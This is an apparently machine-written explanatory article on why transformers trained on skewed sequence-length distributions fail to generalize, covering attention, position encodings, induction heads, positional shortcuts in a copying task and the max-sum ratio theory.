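# Length generalization failure in transformers trained on skewed length distributions

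## Sequence length, skew and unfamiliar inputs

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Length generalization is a model's ability to perform well on sequence lengths absent from its training data, usually longer ones, and transformers are often bad at it. A transformer can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on a longer sequence, or on a sequence of ordinary length whose contents appear in unusual positions. Part of the cause is that most training sets have a skewed length distribution, in which most sequences have one of a few lengths.

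The problem matters more as people give models longer inputs. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's strongest public model has a window of 1 million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Developers rarely rely on training with short sequences alone to prepare a model for inputs that long. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that developers train on short sequences first and then continue training on longer ones.

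### How attention finds earlier tokens

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far, its own included, and gets one score per token. (In a language model a mask hides the later tokens, since the model has to predict them.) The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

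weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values. If one score is much higher than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and attention in effect copies the value at that position.

Length matters here because the sum in the denominator grows with every token. Suppose the right token scores 5 and all the others score 0. Its weight is 0.60 among 100 tokens but less than 0.02 among 10,000. A score gap that is large enough at the training length can therefore be too small at a longer one. Some developers correct for this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight language model released in November, describes multiplying the scores by a factor that rises slowly with position, from 1 at the start of a sequence to about 1.07 at position 2,048 and 1.86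 at position one million.

A head is one such attention computation, with its own learned weights. A transformer runs several heads in parallel in each layer and stacks many layers.

The dot products in attention don't depend on word order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that shuffling the input to plain attention shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same bag of words. A position encoding supplies the order. Absolute encodings give each token a vector for its index, such as "position 137". These vectors can come from a formula or from a learned table with one row per index, but a learned table gives the model nothing useful for rows that training rarely or never reached (a later section discusses this problem). Vaswani's team tried both and found nearly identical results, but preferred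 sine and cosine formulas because these might extrapolate to longer sequences.

Relative encodings instead use the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, for example, lowers an attention score in proportion to that distance. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes as today's default, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's index. Position affects their dot product only through the difference between the two angles, so the effect is the same for tokens 90 and 100 as for tokens 1,090 and 1,100. Li's survey warns that relative encodings don't by themselves solve the length problem, because a formula can yield a value for any position without the model being able to use that position reliably.

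These parts can form an induction head, the mechanism at the centre of this subject. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a rule for completing patterns: after [A][B] … [A], predict [B]. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat", then "on", then the rest of the sentence.

The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces it on the sequence "a b c a b". A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the current token's representation, so the "c" is marked as preceded by "b". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "b" matches this mark, so the head attends to the "c" and copies it to the output. Position matters only in the first step, and only over a distance of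 one token. The match depends on content, so the two occurrences of the repeated token can be any distance apart, and the tokens can be anything. Olsson's team concludes that induction heads can "in some sense" work out of distribution.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that has little or no probability under the training distribution. A sequence can be OOD in three distinct ways, and a model can handle one but fail on another.

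A sequence has an *unseen length* if it is longer or shorter than anything in the training data. Length generalization in the strict sense concerns only these sequences.

A sequence has a *rare length* if that length appeared in training, but seldom. Because the model has trained on a few such sequences, it may handle them poorly without failing completely. Even complete failure is easy to miss. If one training sequence in a hundred is very long, a model that gets every long one wrong can still score 99 percent on its training distribution.

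A sequence has a *new layout* if its length is familiar but its parts are in positions not seen in training. The clearest case is in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), where Kawata, Song and colleagues trained small transformers on a copying task. A trigger token occurs twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed its first occurrence. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With four in each place, the sequence has 11 tokens and the answer is at position 6. With two before the first trigger and six after the answer, the sequence still has 11 tokens, but the answer is at position 4. An induction head still copies the answer, but a model that has learned to copy from position 6 whenever the sequence has 11 tokens copies an irrelevant token. Learning one such position for each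 training length is enough for 100 percent accuracy on the training data.

Kawata et al. count a model as generalizing only if it answers correctly for every combination of the two gaps that fits within a maximum total length, which includes both unseen lengths and new layouts. Other researchers test only longer sequences, so the term "OOD generalization" can refer to different things in different papers.

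### Three quantities called length

The word "length" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the number of tokens in a training sequence (what the network processes as one example), the length of the documents inside that sequence, or the dependency distance, which is the number of tokens between a piece of information and the place where the model needs it. In the copying task, all three change together, because the number of irrelevant tokens determines both the dependency distance and the total length. In language model training, they are almost unrelated because of packing.

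Packing means joining short documents to fill a training window of fixed size. Reflection AI's engineers put an end marker after each document, joined the documents, and cut the resulting stream every 16,384 tokens. The pretraining run used 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.45 billion sequences, all of the same length. This is the most extreme skew a distribution of sequence lengths can have.

The documents inside the windows vary widely in length. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) counted tokens in public training corpora. The median document has 244 tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 77,297 in a collection of books. About 67 median C4 documents would fit into one of Reflection AI's windows. *Moby-Dick* has 283,267 tokens without its chapter headings. A window of 8,192 tokens, which Freeburg says most pretraining still uses, cuts it into 35 pieces.

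The sequence lengths a model trains on depend on how documents are packed into the window. Reflection AI restarts the position count at every document boundary and masks attention so that each token attends only to its own document. A 244-token web page in the middle of a 16,384-token window then behaves like a 244-token sequence, so the training lengths are the document lengths, capped at the window size. With an ordinary mask, which hides only later tokens, a token can attend to everything before it in the window, including unrelated documents. A developer's statement that a model "trained at 16K" is therefore not enough to determine how often it trained with 16,000 tokens of usable context.

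A language model makes a prediction at every token of a window, whereas Kawata's transformers make only one, at the end. A window of 32,768 unmasked tokens contains predictions with one token of context, two tokens, and so on up to the full length. Training on such a window therefore includes short contexts too, but only one prediction in 64 has 512 or fewer tokens of context.

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained the same models on 10 billion tokens from long Project Gutenberg books, using seven window sizes from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on benchmarks of short questions peaked at windows of around 2,048 tokens, and prediction of running text was best at around 8,192. Beyond these points results got worse in models of every size, from 20 million to 750 million parameters. In a control that kept the sequence length but removed the long-range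 context, both the gain and the decline disappeared, so the effects came from the amount of related text available to each prediction rather than from sequence length itself. Their explanation is that when the relevant facts are in the context, training puts less pressure on the model to store them in its weights. Reduced training on short contexts may also contribute, since they found some evidence that the best training length depends on the length of the test questions.

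Language models seem to need only a short context for most predictions, even when more is available. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They hid all but the last 32 tokens of a text, then uncovered more in steps until the model confidently gave the correct next token. For sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases, and the rest form a long tail. The true share of short dependencies is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly with the full text. This leaves out cases in which a distant clue mattered and the model missed it. A stricter test, which requires nearly the same probabilities over all possible next tokens as with the full text, also gives a flatter distribution of required context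 lengths.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds much the same pattern with a different method. It measures how much one character of a text reveals about another at a given distance. Strong correlations fade within 5 to 10 characters, while weak ones persist over thousands.

A language model can therefore train only on 16,384-token sequences and still get little practice using information from 10,000 tokens back. Its training sequences all have the same length, while its dependency distances vary widely and are mostly short. The dependency distances are arguably better to compare with the copying task, since the small transformer there has to learn to use information from earlier in the sequence.

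### What skew looks like and where it comes from

Suppose a training set has sequences of only three lengths, in these proportions:

| Length in tokens | Share of sequences | Share of tokens | Share of attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 32% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 32% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 36% | 91% |

The distribution is heavily skewed when counted by sequences: nine in ten have the same length, whereas an even spread would give each length a third. Counted by tokens, it is almost balanced. A report that "a third of the data is long" may therefore be counting tokens and describing a training set in which long sequences are rare. The max-sum ratio, derived in a later section, summarizes such a distribution in one number, counting by sequences and giving short lengths extra weight.

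The last column shows why developers hesitate to train on a more even mix of lengths. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Doubling the length quadruples the total and doubles the amount per token. In the example, the one sequence in a hundred that is long accounts for nine tenths of the attention computation. Developers can reduce this, for example by limiting how far back some layers attend. In Reflection AI's model, five of every six attention layers reach back only 512 tokens. Long sequences then take less computation, but only the remaining sixth of the layers can connect distant tokens directly.

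The other obstacle is the supply of long text. The median document has a few hundred tokens in each web corpus that Freeburg counted, and books, the obvious source of longer documents, have been disappearing from training mixtures. They made up about 15 percent of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, and 4.5 percent of the data for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Their share was 0.2 percent in the 2024 corpus Dolma, and its successor, Dolma 3, has no book source. Among the replacements Freeburg tested, transcripts of the British parliament are long, with a median of 45,251 tokens. YouTube transcripts are far more plentiful, but half of them have fewer than 1,800 tokens.

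Industrial training data is skewed toward short sequences. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) plots sequence lengths from in-house pretraining jobs, which ran up to 512,000 tokens. The lengths are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with many short sequences and a thin tail of very long ones. Reflection AI's published figures allow a similar estimate for a single model. After pretraining at 16,384 tokens, the company trained on 850 billion tokens in sequences of 32K and another 100 billion in sequences of 512K. The 512K stage supplied about 0.4 percent of all the tokens up to that point, and roughly one in 7,800 of the sequences. The model's advertised context window is twice as long as the sequences in that stage.

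## Copying by content and copying by position

In Kawata and colleagues' copying task, a few tokens in the vocabulary are triggers. To build a training sequence, the researchers pick one trigger and one output token at random. They then write ℓ fillers (irrelevant tokens), the trigger, the output token, another ℓ fillers and the trigger again, after which the model must repeat the output token. The fillers come from the same pool of non-trigger tokens as the output, so a model can find the output token only by what comes before it or by its position. The value of ℓ varies between sequences, and the researchers choose how often each value occurs.

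### One sequence, two rules

In this example, ℓ = 3, # is the trigger and letters stand for the other tokens. The first row below is a possible training sequence, and the second has the same tokens in a new layout.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fillers, then three | K | F | M | # | R | B | D | H | # |
| One filler, then five | K | # | R | F | M | B | D | H | # |

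In the training sequence, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer, R, is at position 5. A model can get R by content, as an induction head does, by finding the earlier # and copying the token after it. It can also get R by position alone. The answer always comes after ℓ fillers and one trigger, at position ℓ + 2, and the input always has T = 2ℓ + 3 tokens, so the answer is at position (T + 1)/2, here (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A model that attends to that position, whatever token is there, is using a positional shortcut. The shortcut is right for every ℓ because the two runs of filler have the same length in every training sequence.

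The second row moves the pair "# R" two places to the left. The input still has nine tokens, so the positional rule still picks position 5 and returns M, a filler. The content rule returns R. The positional rule is now right only when the filler at position 5 happens to match the output, which occurs in about one in 14 sequences with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and two triggers. Six fillers can be split into two nonempty runs in five ways, and the training data contains only the even split.

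A transformer can use the shortcut without doing the arithmetic. The small model in this study has a separate vector for each position, so it can store attention links between positions, such as from 9 to 5 and from 11 to 6. It would have no links for lengths that training never included. A model that had learned the formula would handle longer sequences with equal fillers but still fail on the second row of the table, so testing only longer sequences with equal fillers could miss the error.

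An induction head normally takes two layers. To keep the mathematics tractable, Kawata and colleagues used a single layer and put the previous token's identity directly into each token's input vector. Each rule is then a simple pattern in the attention weights. The positional pattern links position 9 to position 5. The content pattern links a trigger to any token that has the same trigger just before it. When they trained the model with ℓ = 3 only, its weights contained both patterns, but the positional one was much stronger. On a new layout, the two patterns favor different tokens.

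Attention by position also occurs outside this design, and it is sometimes correct. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia (2026) trained a transformer on two reasoning tasks with the same structure, one built on numbers and one on letters. The number task required heads that attend by position and heads that attend by content, whereas the letter task required only content heads. Copying from a fixed position is the right rule when the position carries the information. In the trigger task, it matches the right rule only when the fillers are equal.

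### Why the training data leave the rule open

The argument that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee a general rule has four steps:

1. On every training sequence, the content rule and the positional rule give the same, correct token.
2. Training changes the weights only in response to the model's predictions on training sequences.
3. Accuracy on those sequences, or on fresh ones of the same kind, is therefore the same for a model that uses either rule.
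4. On sequences with unequal fillers the rules disagree, so something other than accuracy must settle what the trained model does there.

Which rule the model learns depends on the initial weights, the architecture, and how strongly each training update reinforces each rule. The data still matter because they determine the updates. Since both rules predict the same token, strengthening either one reduces the error, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error, strengthens both. The distribution of ℓ affects how fast each rule grows, and the next section derives the threshold at which the favored rule changes.

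Step 1 is the most likely to fail outside controlled experiments, because it holds here as a result of how the researchers built the data. If one training sequence in a thousand had unequal fillers, the shortcut would get nearly all of those wrong, and training would push the model somewhat away from it. Natural text surely contains many such exceptions, so the claim has to be weaker for language models. The data may favor the general rule only slightly, and a model can still keep a shortcut that is right nearly all the time.

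In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that fit the same ambiguous data learn the same rule. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training set, every valid string was properly nested, and every invalid string had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify the strings by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but bad nesting. One group of models rejected nearly all of these strings, as the nesting rule requires, and another accepted nearly all.

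A third, smaller group applied a cruder rule to the new strings, checking only whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. These models can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, since it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li's team suspects that the rule was left over from early training and the models had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they trained on. If so, a model can score well on familiar data whether it still uses a shortcut there or has only learned to suppress one.

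The problem had appeared before the copying task. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained shallow transformers to simulate 19 automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and update an internal state. On sequences of 100 symbols, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy for each machine, but accuracy dropped sharply at lengths not seen in training. For the machine that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, the transformers seemed to count all the 1s at once and then look up whether the total was odd, which fails for totals that are rare in training.

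In that paper, "shortcut" means any solution with far fewer layers than the machine has steps, and such a solution can be exactly correct. Liu's team argues that it becomes a shortcut in the usual, pejorative sense when the model has learned only part of it, for example only for the totals that appeared in training.

### Would a larger or longer-trained model find the general rule?

These models are tiny. Perhaps a larger network, or more training, would lead to the content rule, since it is a single rule for all lengths, while the positional shortcut needs a new link for each length.

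Size alone doesn't change the four steps, because a larger model trained on the same sequences still gets no evidence against the shortcut. Its bias toward one rule or the other may differ, but it need not improve steadily with size. In the parentheses experiment, one-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned toward it more than three-layer models did. Even among models of the same depth, the result could depend on the random initial weights. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that, in many cases, model size and the number of training examples don't determine length generalization.

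Vasylenko and colleagues found that a transformer's performance on sequences longer than those in training improved at first, then declined as training continued. Li's team found that weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, pushed models toward more consistent rules. It favored nesting in two-layer models and counting in one- and three-layer models, so a general preference for simplicity didn't reliably lead to the intended rule.

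More computation during training can help models generalize. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that when models take more reasoning steps during training, results on unfamiliar inputs can keep improving after accuracy on familiar ones has levelled off. The effect appeared both in transformers that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly and in language models trained by reinforcement learning with larger token budgets. The paper proposes that extra steps change which solutions the model can reach, and that regularization (any pressure toward simpler solutions, such as weight decay) then suppresses the shortcuts. It adds that a shortcut can persist if regularization doesn't penalize it strongly. A positional link that is always right in training may be one of these, so more computation doesn't replace training examples on which the shortcut fails.

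### Connected graphs: an algorithm and a heuristic

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026) studies a quite different task and goes further, because its theory gives the exact limit of what a model of a given depth can compute. Ye and colleagues trained transformers to take a table of the direct links between the points (nodes) of a network and decide, for every pair of nodes, whether some path joins them.

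Repeated matrix multiplication solves the task. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes have a direct link, and also on the diagonal, so that each node links to itself. An entry of A × A is positive exactly when a path of at most two links joins the two nodes, and an entry of A × A × A when a path of at most three does. The simplified transformer in the theory multiplies three copies of its current table in each layer, so its reach triples each time, to 3 links after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. A graph's diameter is the longest distance between any two connected nodes, counting links along the shortest path. Ye's team proved that a model with L layers can be correct on every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. They also proved that this limit is exact for models without negative weights, since any such model fails on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1 when the graphs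 are large enough.

The competing heuristic counts each node's neighbors and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many. This is often right on random graphs, because well-linked nodes tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails on graphs made of two separate groups in which every node is linked to every other node in its group.

Ye's team trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, with each possible link present with probability 0.08. The models almost always got every pair of nodes right on new random graphs, but almost never did on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two fully linked groups of ten. The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 links apart, which is just within reach of two layers, so lack of capacity can't explain the failure on the chains. The team also tried a wide range of training settings and added layers, but every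 model still failed.

In their explanation, the algorithm and the heuristic both grow early in training because both help with easy pairs. Later, disconnected graphs within the model's reach weaken the heuristic, which wrongly joins separate clusters. Connected graphs beyond the model's reach strengthen it, because it correctly predicts that distant pairs are connected when the algorithm can't detect this. The share of graphs beyond the model's reach then determines which one dominates. The proof assumes non-negative weights and a symmetry between nodes, but the researchers found nearly the same symmetry in models they trained without imposing it.

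As a remedy, the theory suggests leaving out training graphs that are too hard. When Ye's team trained an ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it generalized to the two chains, and the restriction also helped with the fully linked groups. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but leaving out too many graphs did. A one-layer model, whose limit is 3, did best when it trained on diameters up to 3. With a cutoff of 2 it handled short chains but not longer ones, and with a cutoff of 4 it had trouble even with short chains.

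This may also be why extra layers didn't help. A graph of 20 nodes can't have a diameter above 19, while three layers can handle diameters up to 27, so a three-layer model never trains on a graph at that limit. A deeper model may need harder examples before it learns to use its depth.

In the copying task, the shortcut and the general rule both fit the training data perfectly. Neither does in the graph task, where the heuristic fails on some random graphs and two layers of matrix multiplication miss the most distant pairs, so the model reaches its near-perfect score by mixing the two. Long examples therefore have opposite effects in the two tasks. In the graph task, they reinforce the heuristic once they exceed what the model can compute. In the copying task, an induction head can reach the earlier trigger in a single attention step at any distance, provided the trigger's attention score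 stands out enough from the others. Long copying sequences thus remain solvable by the general rule, so adding them to the training mixture doesn't carry the same risk.

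## The max-sum ratio and why it decides the outcome

Training on the copying task strengthens the content rule and the positional rule at the same time, and Kawata and colleagues calculated how strong each becomes in their small transformer. The balance depends almost entirely on the max-sum ratio, a number computed from the distribution of filler lengths in the training data.

### The definition

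Let q(ℓ) be the fraction of training sequences with filler length ℓ. The max-sum ratio is

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all ℓ)

The max-sum ratio R is the largest value of p(ℓ)/ℓ divided by the sum of p(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths, where p(ℓ) is the probability of length ℓ. Because of the 1/ℓ weight, a sequence with 10 fillers in each run counts four times as much as one with 40. If half the sequences have ℓ = 10 and half have ℓ = 40, the weighted values are 0.05 and 0.0125, so R = 0.05/0.0625 = 0.8. Without the weights, R would be the probability of the most common length, here 0.5.

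Dividing the weighted values by their sum gives a second distribution over the same lengths, and R is the largest share in that distribution. R equals 1 when all sequences have the same length. With m different lengths, its minimum is 1/m, which it reaches only if longer sequences are proportionally more common. A low R means no single length dominates after the weighting.

The max-sum ratio is justified because the same maximum and the same sum appear in the weights of the trained model. Many other formulas also fall as a distribution spreads out, so measuring diversity would not be reason enough to choose this one.

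### A model simple enough to calculate

The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- The transformer has one layer with one attention head. A value matrix turns the output of attention directly into a score for each possible next token.
- A single key-query matrix replaces the usual separate query and key matrices. The attention score between two tokens comes from multiplying their input vectors through this matrix.
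- Each input vector has three blocks, for the token's position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. Every block is one-hot, meaning that it has a single 1 in the slot for that position or token and 0 everywhere else.
- Both matrices start at zero.
- Training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix, then one on the key-query matrix, each on its own batch of data.
- The vocabulary, of size N, is large. The number of triggers, K, is well below the cube root of N, and sequences are much shorter than N/K². Every training sequence has ℓ of at least 4.

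The block for the previous token replaces a missing layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to do what an induction head does.

Kawata's model also makes length generalization easier by supplying the previous token at every position, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn to look one position back. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer model on sequences of 256 tokens and found that its first layer learned this step much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. They think this is because each trigger usually first appears early in the sequence. With absolute positions, the model has to learn the step separately for each position, so it may never learn it for positions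 that rarely come up in training.

The idea of analyzing only a few gradient steps, and the order of those steps, also come from Bietti and colleagues. They froze some of the matrices for the first 300 training iterations and found that the key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix, which plays the role of the value matrix here, had learned something. The output matrix could learn by itself while attention was still nearly uniform. In the one-layer model, the value matrix must learn first because, while it is zero, the output is zero wherever the model attends, so no change in attention can reduce the error.

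### First step: every token votes for itself

Before training, all attention scores are zero, so the softmax gives each of the T = 2ℓ + 3 input tokens a weight of 1/T. The value matrix then multiplies the average of the input vectors. This matrix is also zero, so every token in the vocabulary gets probability 1/N.

The first gradient step strengthens the connection between whatever is in that average and the correct next token. Most of the average carries no information about the answer, because the fillers are random and the positions are the same whatever the answer is. Only the answer token itself reliably appears with the answer, once in the identity block at position ℓ + 2 and once in the previous-token block at position ℓ + 3. Each appearance contributes 1/T of the average.

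After this step, each non-trigger token in the input slightly raises its own score as the next token. The model is now a "bag of words" that favors tokens in the sequence without preferring the one at the right position. Training sequences of all lengths produce the same kind of increase, so its size is the average of 1/T over the training data. This factor is the same for both rules, so it cancels in a comparison between them.

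### Second step: four links

Because tokens now vote, the output depends on where the model attends. The answer gets votes from position ℓ + 2, which contains it, and position ℓ + 3, whose previous-token block contains it. The second gradient step raises the attention scores between the last token (the second trigger, which supplies the query) and these two positions, and slightly lowers the scores for all other positions.

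Longer training sequences change the key-query matrix less. When attention is uniform over T tokens, each token has weight 1/T, so a small increase in its score raises its weight by about 1/T of that increase. The sequence therefore changes the matrix in proportion to 1/T, which is why R contains inverse lengths.

The gradient step links every feature in the query vector to every feature in the two key vectors, whether or not that feature made the two positions useful. The query vector contains position T, the trigger and the filler before the trigger. The key vector at ℓ + 2 contains that position, the answer token and, in its previous-token block, the trigger. Fillers and answers vary from sequence to sequence, so links that involve them are spread thinly over the vocabulary and nearly vanish. Lemma 7 in Kawata and colleagues gives the four links that remain, which connect each of two query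 features, "position T" and "this trigger", to each of two key features, "position ℓ + 2 or ℓ + 3" and "preceded by this trigger". With a single length and a single trigger, all four are equally strong.

The link from position T to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 is the positional shortcut. The link from the trigger to the token preceded by the same trigger is the induction head. The other two links, which join a position to a token, are cross terms that the main explanation omits but the full proof includes. They matter for lengths that the model never trained on, as shown below, but barely affect the threshold.

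### Why a maximum and a sum

Now suppose the training data contain several filler lengths. The shortcut needs a separate link for each, such as position 23 to position 12 for ℓ = 10 and position 83 to position 42 for ℓ = 40. Each link grows only on sequences of its length, so its strength is q(ℓ)/T. At test time the last token is at one position, so only one link applies, and the shortcut's strength is at most the largest value of q(ℓ)/T.

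The induction head uses the same link at every length. Sequences with ℓ = 10 and ℓ = 40 both strengthen the connection from # to "preceded by #", so the induction signal is the sum of q(ℓ)/T over all lengths. Dividing the strongest shortcut by this sum gives the max-sum ratio with T in place of ℓ. Since T = 2ℓ + 3 is nearly proportional to ℓ, the substitution changes the ratio by a factor of at most 1.5, and Kawata and colleagues don't distinguish the two versions. In the example with lengths 10 and 40, the ratio is 0.78 with T and 0.8 with ℓ.

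With more than one trigger, the comparison shifts. The training data divide evenly among K triggers, and a sequence with trigger # does nothing for the link that recognizes a different trigger. Each trigger's induction link therefore has only 1/K of the full strength. The shortcut doesn't suffer in this way, because a sequence strengthens the link from position 23 to position 12 whichever trigger it contains. The shortcut is then stronger than the induction head when

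largest q(ℓ)/T > (sum of q(ℓ)/T) ÷ K, or roughly R > 1/K

The threshold is around one half with two triggers and around one hundredth with a hundred. Perhaps surprisingly, more triggers make the general rule harder to learn. Greater variety doesn't encourage a rule that works for any trigger, because the model can't learn one. One-hot vectors for different tokens have nothing in common, so the model learns K separate links, one for each trigger, and a token that was never a trigger in training has none. Olsson's team describes induction heads that complete patterns of arbitrary tokens, which is a more general ability than the one in this proof.

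Some evidence suggests that extra triggers also make learning harder in a less simplified model. When Bietti and colleagues let any token act as a trigger instead of a fixed few, their two-layer transformer learned to copy more slowly. They suspect this is because the key-query matrix had to store more triggers. But using fewer fixed triggers also slowed learning in their data, apparently because the output matrix had fewer output tokens to learn from. In Kawata's task, every training sequence contains exactly one answer to predict, however many triggers there are, so extra triggers only make learning harder.

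### What the theorems guarantee

Kawata and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) state the result as two theorems. Theorem 5 assumes unlimited training data and involves two thresholds, ε₁ and ε₂, both of order 1/K. If R is below ε₁, the trained model is correct for every combination of filler gaps within the maximum length. If R is above ε₂, it fails on some test sequences.

The theorem also requires suitable learning rates. The rate for the value matrix must be at most of constant order, and the product of the two rates must be at least of order (N³/K³) log N, so the other rate must be large. The differences between attention scores are tiny after one step, and the large rate magnifies them until the token with the highest score gets nearly all of the attention. A small advantage for one link over the other therefore decides the outcome, which makes the transition sharp.

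"Right" here means that the correct token gets the highest probability. With a value matrix this small, every token's probability stays close to 1/N, and the correct token's is only slightly higher. Ordinary training would then raise it, but Theorem 5 doesn't cover those later steps. The theorem describes which rule has the advantage at the start, and experiments are needed to tell whether that advantage lasts.

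Theorem 6 gives the same kind of transition for a finite training set, with high probability, if the set is large enough. Up to logarithmic factors, the key-query step needs on the order of

(N³/K²) × (sum of √q(ℓ))²

sequences. The last factor is 1 when all sequences have the same length and m when m lengths are equally common, so a more diverse training set also has to be larger. The value step needs on the order of N⁵/K² sequences times the same factor, divided by the square of the average of 1/ℓ. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies this requirement by 32, and doubling every length multiplies it by four.

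These sample sizes are sufficient, but apparently much larger than necessary. One experiment used 16 tokens, two triggers and six equally common lengths from 3 to 8. For that setup, the formula for the value step gives about 38 million sequences, before any constants, but the induction signal was already dominant after training on 8,192.

Neither theorem gives the constants. "Of order 1/K" means that ε₁ and ε₂ are each a fixed multiple of 1/K when K is large, but ε₁ could be a small fraction of 1/K and ε₂ several times as large. Neither theorem applies between the two thresholds, where the model might generalize, or fail on some layouts and not others.

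Solving the proof's inequalities for R gives numerical thresholds that the paper does not state. This calculation uses the version of R with T in place of ℓ and ignores terms that vanish as the vocabulary grows. The proof guarantees generalization when R is at most 0.4/(7K + 6) and failure when R is at least 6.5/(K − 35). With K = 100 triggers, these thresholds are about 0.0006 and 0.1, while the simple comparison of signals puts the transition near 0.01. With 41 triggers or fewer, the failure threshold exceeds 1 or is not meaningful, so the proof does not guarantee failure for any R, even when every training sequence has the same length. Failure is still likely with so few triggers, since the shortcut dominated the model trained only with ℓ = 3, which had two triggers. The guarantees are loose because of generous rounding in the proof, which is meant only to establish the order 1/K.

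The assumptions bound the sequence length for a similar reason. Links that involve random tokens leave errors of relative size K/N in the attention scores, while the induction signal is only of order 1/(TK). The signal stands out if T is much smaller than N/K². The theorems therefore don't apply to long sequences with a modest vocabulary, even if R is small.

### Which test sequences fail

Theorem 5 guarantees only that some failing sequence exists when R is high, and its proof shows how to build one. The proof uses the filler length with the largest weighted share and moves the first trigger and its answer without changing the total number of tokens. The shortcut then sends attention to ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, which hold only fillers. Both positions contribute to predicting the filler at ℓ + 2, the first through its identity block and the second through its previous-token block. For simplicity,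 the researchers make all fillers in this test the same token, so the model outputs that token whichever fillers it wrongly attends to.

They also rule out shifts of one place to the left and of one or two places to the right, because these leave the trigger or the answer in or next to the positions that the shortcut picks. If the pair moves one place to the right, for example, the answer lands on ℓ + 3, where the shortcut helps the model find it. A test that moves the trigger only slightly can therefore make a model look more general than it is.

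Finding all the sequences that fail requires adding the strengths of the four links. Let share(ℓ) be q(ℓ)/T divided by its sum over all lengths, so the largest share is R (in the version with T). In these units, the links from the last token have the following strengths.

| Feature of the last token | Earlier tokens it is linked to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Its position, T (positional shortcut) | Positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 | share(ℓ) |
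| Its trigger (induction head) | The token after the same trigger | 1/K |
| Its position, T (cross term) | The token after any trigger | share(ℓ)/K |
| Its trigger (cross term) | Positions j + 2 and j + 3, for every trained length j | share(j)/K |

The links from position T exist only if some training sequence ended its input there. The shortcut therefore requires a test sequence whose total length appeared in training, and it is strong only if that length made up a large share of the training data. So the failure in Theorem 5 occurs mainly on new layouts at lengths seen in training, especially the most common one. In the usual picture of length generalization, by contrast, a model does well at its training lengths and fails beyond them.

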